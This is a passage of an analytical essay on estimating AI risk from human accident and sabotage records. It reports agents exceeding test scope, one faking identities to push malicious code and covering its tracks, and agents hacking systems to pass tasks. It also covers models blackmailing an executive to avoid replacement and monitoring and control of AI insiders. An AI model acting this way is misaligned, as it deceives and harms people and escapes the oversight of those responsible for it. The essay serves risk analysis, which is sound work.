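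In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the models is large, but the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Later agents also found and used public messages and accounts that earlier agents had left online.

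In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

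Nobody had told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, according to Out-Law, a legal news service, citing AISI's technical report. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This would be a good defence for a human operator accused of breaking a rule, but it does not cover every case, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

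In a human inquiry, covering one's tracks would be strong evidence that the person knew something was wrong. It is weaker evidence here, because an agent that believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise might also cover its tracks while playing an attacker. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and described its evidence as mixed.

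The agent was again trying to complete its task, but it meant people to run malicious code, which harms those who run it. If the agent knew that the project was real, it intended that harm, even if only as a means to its goal. That would make this case closer to sabotage than the Hugging Face intrusion, in which most agents were looking for information.

### Experiments with fictional companies

Anthropic had already studied more direct conflicts between a model's aims and its employer's in its 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment", which used 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read in the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It could accept being replaced or use the affair to blackmail him.

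In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Many models acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. Telling them not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate the behaviour. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and many models cancelled the alert that would have brought help.

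These appear to be the clearest cases of sabotage, because the model knowingly did wrong, using a threat or a death to protect its position or its assigned goal. But the researchers wrote the scenarios to leave few other options, and put the affair and the planned replacement close together in a short set of emails. A model trained on a lot of fiction might continue the story in the obvious direction. The researchers acknowledged this problem and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

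The researchers also found that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved only because it recognised a test. But the scenario was artificial in both groups, so the result does not show what the model would do in a real company.

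| Case | Known limit crossed? | Was harm intended? | Closest human category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Often, by their own reasoning | No, they wanted a passing score | Violation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real target and continued | No | Mistake, then a violation in perhaps two of four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5, software package | Raised the problem, then explained it away | Only to a target it took for simulated | Mistake |
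| Anthropic's research model | No, it stopped on recognising a real target | No | Mistake |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Unclear, with no explicit ban | Yes, as a means, if it knew the project was real | Between violation and sabotage |
| Models in the 2025 experiments | Often, by their own reasoning | Yes, as a means | Sabotage, in a fictional setting |

### Did the tests cause the behaviour?

According to Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the 2026 incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. The timing makes this unlikely for the largest incident, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI's account is also embarrassing, since its staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run in late June and decided they did not need to stop it.

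A better objection is that the testers created the conditions for the behaviour. They told agents to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks and removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI describes the intrusion as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". The evidence supports part of this objection. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

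OpenAI also found similar behaviour in training tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach, so it tried to break into one of the few systems available to it to get internet access. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the site did not allow, so it took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there. Neither agent was told to attack anything, but neither could complete its task by the permitted route. Missing files and faulty tools are also common in ordinary work.

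### Can a model intend anything?

Investigators write that agents "wanted" a score or "believed" that a check existed. A sceptic may reply that a language model produces plausible text, and that a sentence such as "we should continue" no more shows what the model intends than a line in a play shows what the actor intends. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what caused the action.

Some of the evidence comes from the agents' behavior rather than their words. Agents given impossible tasks were far more likely to look for a way to cheat, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board. Agents spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never set up, because they had read about it in a paper on the test. An observer who assumed that the agents wanted to pass and believed the check existed would have predicted this well. Investigators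 similarly treated the Germanwings co-pilot's altitude settings as actions that made sense only if he had a certain aim. This use of "intent" does not require a model to have feelings or a conscious plan.

The agents may instead have been repeating habits from training. OpenAI found that one agent had copied a hidden answer during training and received a reward for it, which made such behaviour more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. But a habitual act can also be intentional, as when a worker takes a shortcut every day knowing that it is forbidden.

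METR's findings about motives have weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made that agent's behaviour look better than it was. METR could not rule out that the readers had deliberately misled it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions.

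The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers.

Researchers can in principle rerun a model in the same situation, changing one detail at a time, which investigators cannot do with a pilot who died in a crash. METR could not do this with the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks off-limits systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary results, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.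 OpenAI has an interest in that result, and outsiders would need access to the models to check it.

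## What the human record implies for AI risk estimates

An estimator who starts from an accident rate for human operators has to decide whether to add an allowance for misalignment.

One could argue that an estimate of AI risk based on human accident rates needs no separate allowance for misalignment. Some pilots and plant workers have caused disasters while pursuing their own aims. If the accident record includes those disasters, a rate taken from it already covers failures driven by an operator's aims, and a separate allowance would count them twice. This argument works better for violations than for sabotage, and it assumes that AI agents behave much like the people they replace.

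### Who argues for and against an allowance

The argument above is a reconstruction. The most similar published argument is Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* Hanson, an economist, treats the feared AI catastrophe as an extreme case of the principal-agent problem, in which someone relies on an agent whose interests differ from their own. He thinks that what economists know about this problem counts against a catastrophe. He also points out that most innovation has come in small steps across many industries, which makes it unlikely that one AI system would suddenly outgrow all the others.

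Hanson's case concerns how much people could lose to their agents, not how often accidents happen, so it supports the no-allowance argument only indirectly. Economists have also mostly studied agents that are people or firms, which courts and competitors can restrain. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same theory to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, which it treats as a real danger. The theory explains why hidden information and conflicting goals cause losses, but not how large those losses will be.

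*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds of harm, such as leaks and sabotage, that AI models and human insiders could cause in sensitive government work. An insider is someone who can do harm through authorised access, such as an employee with a password. The memorandum calls the potential risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human insiders, which seems to help the no-allowance argument, but it gives no rates and so doesn't justify using the human figure for AI. It also suggests that AI models may be more dangerous than human staff, because agencies have programmes to catch human insiders and few that cover AI.

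The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI differs from older technologies. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers capable AI systems that plan ahead and might seek power their developers did not intend them to have. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and later at more than 10 per cent. He based these estimates on a series of premises, not on accident rates. One of his reasons for concern is that planes and nuclear plants "are never actively *trying* to appear safer than they are", while a sufficiently sophisticated AI system might be.

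Carlsmith compares AI with machines. The difference is smaller if the comparison includes the people who operate the machines, because the Germanwings co-pilot tried to appear healthier than he was. This is an inference, since Carlsmith's comparison does not cover pilots. Still, aviation became safe with the help of thousands of pilots who reported faults and wanted to land safely, so its record is weak evidence about a system in which many operators work against the safety measures.

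Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* addresses the base-rate question more directly. It uses many kinds of past events to make starting estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people. One reason it gives for distrusting figures based on known extinction threats, such as asteroids, is that AGI is "agential" and therefore probably more damaging than an accidental risk. That objection is sound for asteroids, which have no operators, but weaker for airline accidents, because pilots caused some of them deliberately.

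The way an estimator divides up the risks can also cause double counting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents, which happen without anyone realising the consequences, from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. An estimator who uses a human accident rate for accidents and then adds a separate figure for misalignment has probably counted some violations twice. The no-allowance argument is correct in this case.

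### Correcting a published rate

Publishers of accident rates often remove sabotage but keep violations. Correcting for the removed events is simple if their share is known. Suppose the full rate is *F* and the publisher removed a share *s* of the events. The published rate *P* covers only the rest:

*P* = *F* × (1 − *s*), so *F* = *P* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Estimates of *s* from the aviation figures vary widely, depending on whether the analyst counts crashes or deaths and which crashes they accept as deliberate.

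| Share (*s*) | What it measures | Increase in the published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | Pilot suicides among fatal US air accidents, 1993–2012 | 0.33% |
| About 4% | LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 among fatal airline crashes in the 2010s | About 4% |
| 9.5% | The same two crashes' share of deaths on Western-built jets, 2012–2021 | 10% |
| 19.5% | The same share of deaths, with Malaysia Airlines 370 added | 24% |
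| About 24% | The same, with China Eastern 5735 added, although it crashed in 2022 | 32% |

The 0.33 per cent share suits an estimate of fatal accidents in American aviation, most of which involve small aircraft. Adding the suicides back barely changes that estimate. A share near 24 per cent raises the death rate by about a third, but it applies only to deaths on large jets, and only if both disputed crashes were deliberate. Using that share to correct the number of crashes would add far too many, because a deliberate airliner crash kills more people than a typical fatal accident.

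The formula also works only if the publisher removed the deliberate events. The Aviation Safety Network keeps deliberate crashes in its database, so applying the correction to a rate that includes them would count them twice. Boeing removes crashes of unknown cause as well as deliberate ones, and adding the unexplained crashes back to its totals would not show that anyone caused them on purpose.

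Even an increase of a third is small compared with the effect of choosing a different reference class. Freitas-Groff's starting estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six, a difference of more than 1,600 times. Within a single class, the estimate also depends heavily on the averaging method. For product defects, such as car recalls and withdrawn drugs, the weighted arithmetic mean is 2.29 per cent and the weighted geometric mean is 0.0645 per cent.

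Past inventions pose a different problem, because none has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a standard statistical assumption. If *n* threatening inventions have not caused extinction, the assumption gives the next one a 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) chance of doing so. With 81 inventions, the chance is 0.61 per cent. The 0.5 comes from the starting assumption, not from history, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The choice of which inventions count as threatening is also subjective, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges.

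*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but existential risk from AI has no such reference class. This is a strong objection to giving a precise probability of extinction. It applies less to smaller disasters, such as an AI agent wrecking a chemical plant, because investigators have recorded how people wrecked chemical plants in the past.

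### The same categories at different rates

A complete human accident rate includes errors, violations and sabotage, but only at the rates at which people commit them. An AI agent may commit them at different rates, so the human total could be wrong for AI even if the record covers every kind of failure an AI agent might cause. This is the main weakness in the no-allowance argument.

The invented example of fifty chemical plants makes this easier to see. The plants had 0.005 toxic releases per plant-year, of which errors caused 0.002, violations 0.002 and sabotage 0.001. Now suppose that an AI operator causes half as many releases by error, twice as many by violation and five times as many by sabotage:

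(0.002 × 0.5) + (0.002 × 2) + (0.001 × 5) = 0.010

The total is double the human rate. If the AI operator instead made half as many errors and never broke a rule or intended harm, the total would be 0.001, a fifth of the human rate. The multipliers, like the plants, are invented, and the method follows from the definitions of the three categories, not from any published study of AI.

The example also shows what an allowance for misalignment should contain. If the authority had excluded sabotage, the published rate would be 0.004. The estimator would need to add 0.002 for the extra violations and 0.005 for all the sabotage, then subtract 0.001 for the errors the AI operator avoids. Adding all 0.004 of the AI operator's violations would count the human share twice. Making no adjustment would be correct only if the changes cancelled out.

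Choosing the multipliers is harder than doing the calculation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to improve their scores behaved most like people committing violations, which accident rates usually include. The models that chose blackmail in Anthropic's experiment with a fictional company behaved more like saboteurs, whom the rates often exclude. Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals and chose harm when the experimenters had blocked those ways, which resembles a situational violation. The multiplier may therefore depend as much on how often employers give agents impossible tasks as on the agents themselves.

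### Pilots, plant workers and AI agents

Martin and Mercer (2025) compare human and AI insiders in detail in *I'm Sorry Dave*. They take characteristics from known cases of human insiders, such as intent, covertness and access, and argue that these also make sense for AI. They add that similar behaviour may have different causes. Those causes determine whether an accident rate based on human operators will stay the same for AI operators.

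Pilots and AI systems differ obviously in how they are selected and trained. Pilots are people, whose motives are broadly familiar, and airlines train and observe them for years. AI developers adjust a model until it performs well, often without knowing what aims this has given it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The system may have learned to look for green arrows rather than exits, in which case it would pass every test until someone put the arrow elsewhere.

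Examiners have the same difficulty with people, though, since they too judge mostly by behaviour. They rated the Germanwings co-pilot's flying above standard. AI models are also much easier to test than people. Martin and Mercer suggest that evaluating one might take a day with enough resources, because automated tests run quickly and models don't get fatigued. If a model behaves well in *n* independent and realistic runs, its rate of bad behaviour is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. So 30,000 clean runs, far more than any airline could put a pilot through, would suggest a rate below one in 10,000.

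The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges later, so its claim that no evaluation before deployment can detect one is true by definition. The claim does not show how common such agents are. The agents in the 2026 incidents misbehaved during tests, where developers could find out.

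Fear of death and punishment restrains people, and it is unclear whether anything comparable restrains an AI agent. A pilot who breaks a rule usually risks his own life along with his passengers'. An AI agent does not die in a crash, and Martin and Mercer doubt whether anyone can yet hold one meaningfully accountable. However, AI models may also lack some human motives for doing harm. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, they do not betray people for money, ideology, coercion or ego.

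An agent with a goal would still have a reason to avoid being caught if its developers would then stop it from reaching that goal. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who mainly wants money for himself. His employer pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. These measures work even though Bob doesn't share his employer's aims, but they might fail if he were much better at hacking or avoiding detection.

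The threat of being shut down could also provoke an agent. Martin and Mercer thought this unlikely in April 2025, arguing that current models were not self-aware and so would not turn hostile over plans to decommission them. Later that year, Anthropic reported that models facing replacement had used blackmail. The scenario was fictional, but the result counts against the prediction because the models acted on the news of their replacement, whether or not they were self-aware.

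Fear of death also affects which human cases are relevant. Anyone who deliberately crashes the aircraft they are flying has to accept dying, so the aviation record contains only people whom fear of death did not stop. Whoever drained the oil from the turbine at Doel 4 could expect to survive. Industrial sabotage may therefore be a better comparison for AI agents than pilot murder-suicide, although the databases have less reliable counts of it.

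Colleagues sometimes stop a dangerous operator, as the crews of JetBlue's New York to Las Vegas flight and FedEx 705 did. These interventions lower the accident rates recorded for human operators. An AI agent may work alone, or alongside copies of itself that go along with its actions, as most of OpenAI's agents on the shared message board did.

Developers can replace some of this protection by logging an agent's actions, limiting its permissions and having people or other AI systems review its work. These measures can be more thorough than a co-pilot's attention. But an airline's accident rate reflects the presence of a co-pilot, so an estimator who borrows that rate without checking that such measures exist may underestimate the risk.

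The damage one operator can do also differs. Carlsmith describes the harm from a plane crash or a failed bridge as limited, contained and passive. He thinks a misaligned AI system that can copy itself and gain resources is more like an engineered virus, which becomes harder to stop as it spreads. The crashes used to calculate an airline base rate killed at most a few hundred people each, so the rate provides no information about events thousands of times worse.

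Carlsmith says such a system might not succeed, because it might need computing power, money, factories or human help, and large projects are hard to hide. Martin and Mercer add that AI systems have little direct ability to handle physical objects, although robots and drones are increasing it. The destruction an AI agent can cause therefore depends heavily on what people connect it to. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the US Department of War has already put AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users.

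The last difference is motive. In most confirmed cases of suicide by aircraft, a lone pilot wanted to die and crashed the aircraft to do it. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems for which harm would be useful, perhaps because people stand in the way of some other aim. Such a system could cause harm without hating anyone, but it would have no reason to cause a crash that gained it nothing. The rate of pilot suicides could therefore overestimate the risk from AI as well as underestimate it.

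An agent pursuing a goal should act more often when it expects to succeed, whereas a despairing pilot may act regardless of what happens afterwards. Carlsmith expects that, other things being equal, misaligned systems will do fewer things that get them caught as they become better at predicting consequences. A fall in the number of incidents could therefore mean that AI agents had become safer, or only that they had become more selective about when to act. Carlsmith also notes that better detection would make the number more informative.

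Some people in the record did pursue goals, such as the bilge-pipe engineers and, according to prosecutors, the FedEx flight engineer. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence to a foreign state and went undetected for decades. Such people resemble a goal-directed AI agent more closely than the pilots in the suicide studies do. However, nobody has a reliable count of undetected spies, or of the years that loyal officials worked without betraying anyone.

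### Ten thousand people or ten thousand copies

People who commit sabotage usually decide to do so independently of one another. Copies of an AI model have the same training, so an unwanted disposition in one is likely to exist in all of them. This creates a risk of correlated failure, in which many copies fail together from the same cause.

Suppose an industry employs 10,000 people to operate its plants, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of committing sabotage in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

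1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The expected number of saboteurs is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. The chance of ten or more in the same year is about one in nine million.

Now suppose the industry replaces these people with 10,000 copies of one AI model. There is a one in 10,000 chance that training has disposed the model to commit sabotage that year, in which case every copy does it. The expected number of saboteurs is still one, but there is a 99.99 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 0.01 per cent chance that all 10,000 copies sabotage their plants.

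The copies need not all behave alike, because they receive different instructions and work in different places, and companies adapt models for particular jobs. In AISI's tests, for example, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only some of its runs. A third version of the example assumes a one in 1,000 chance that the model has a bad disposition and, if it does, a one in ten chance that each copy acts on it.

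| | Independent people | Identical copies | Copies that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of saboteurs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number if anyone acts | 1.6 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

All three damage the same number of plants on average, but they would affect a country differently. It can repair one plant a year but might not recover from losing a thousand at once.

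Carlsmith argues that the safety of AI systems from different developers may be correlated, for instance because all the developers find the same problem hard to solve. Carlsmith also argues that copies of a misaligned system may coordinate much better than groups of people can. Neither the independent workers in the example nor the pilots in the accident record had that advantage.

The example also suggests that correlation makes a good track record less informative. Ten thousand people who work for a year without sabotage provide 10,000 separate pieces of evidence about how people behave, while 10,000 identical copies of a model provide something closer to one. If one in ten new models had a disposition that would lead to a disaster in its first year, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) that ten models in a row would get through their first years safely. An analyst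 who then divided the number of disasters by the total hours worked by all the copies would get a rate of zero, but would have little reason to trust it.

Human operators can also fail together. All RBMK reactors had the same dangerous type of control rod, and their operators had the same false understanding of the reactivity margin. The human record therefore contains some correlated risk, though mostly from shared equipment and training rather than shared intentions.

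Shared dispositions also make repairs easier. If a developer discovers a dangerous disposition in one copy, it can withdraw or retrain them all, much as regulators can ground every aircraft of a faulty type. An airline that dismisses one dangerous pilot learns little about the others. The benefit depends on some copies revealing the disposition before most of them can do serious damage. Carlsmith calls such early, containable failures "warning shots", and thinks they may become less common as systems get better at predicting which behaviour people will detect. He also warns that developers who mean to train a system not to lie might instead train it not to tell detectable lies.

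### Concealment, authorised access and trust

Some features of the human record may carry over to AI even if the rates do not. One is concealment, as in the Germanwings case. Martin and Mercer argue that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that nothing is happening. They think AI insiders could be even harder to detect, because an AI system works faster than people and has probably learned about many human cases from its training data.

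These estimates may be too pessimistic about detection, because an agent's reasoning and logs can provide so much evidence. But those records help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI let its test continue despite an early warning.

Pilots and insiders also both have authorised access, such as entry to the cockpit or a password. Martin and Mercer describe how employees collect permissions as they change jobs, because nobody cancels the old ones. Edward Snowden, who took large quantities of classified documents from the US government, exploited the access he had and then expanded it. An AI agent could also expand its access by telling a system administrator that it needs more to finish its work. This would often be true, so a false request would be hard to recognise.

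Safeguards can also fail because their designers assumed that the operator was loyal, as with the cockpit door on the Germanwings flight. Pistillo and colleagues found that most American rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", which may not cover AI models. They recommend testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm if the testing and monitoring failed. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, also by Martin and Mercer, similarly distinguishes checks before an organisation trusts someone from monitoring afterwards. Both are necessary because, as Martin and Mercer note, most known human insiders turned against their employers only after joining.

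Safety planners can also drop the assumption of loyalty altogether. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company it calls RobotCorp. The case assumes that the company's AI is misaligned but that the staff can be trusted, and it relies on monitoring and controls to catch any harmful action. When the reviewers compared it with British guidance on human insiders, they found that it overlooked ways in which people and AI could do harm together. For example, the AI might influence employees or help an outsider gain access to the company's systems.
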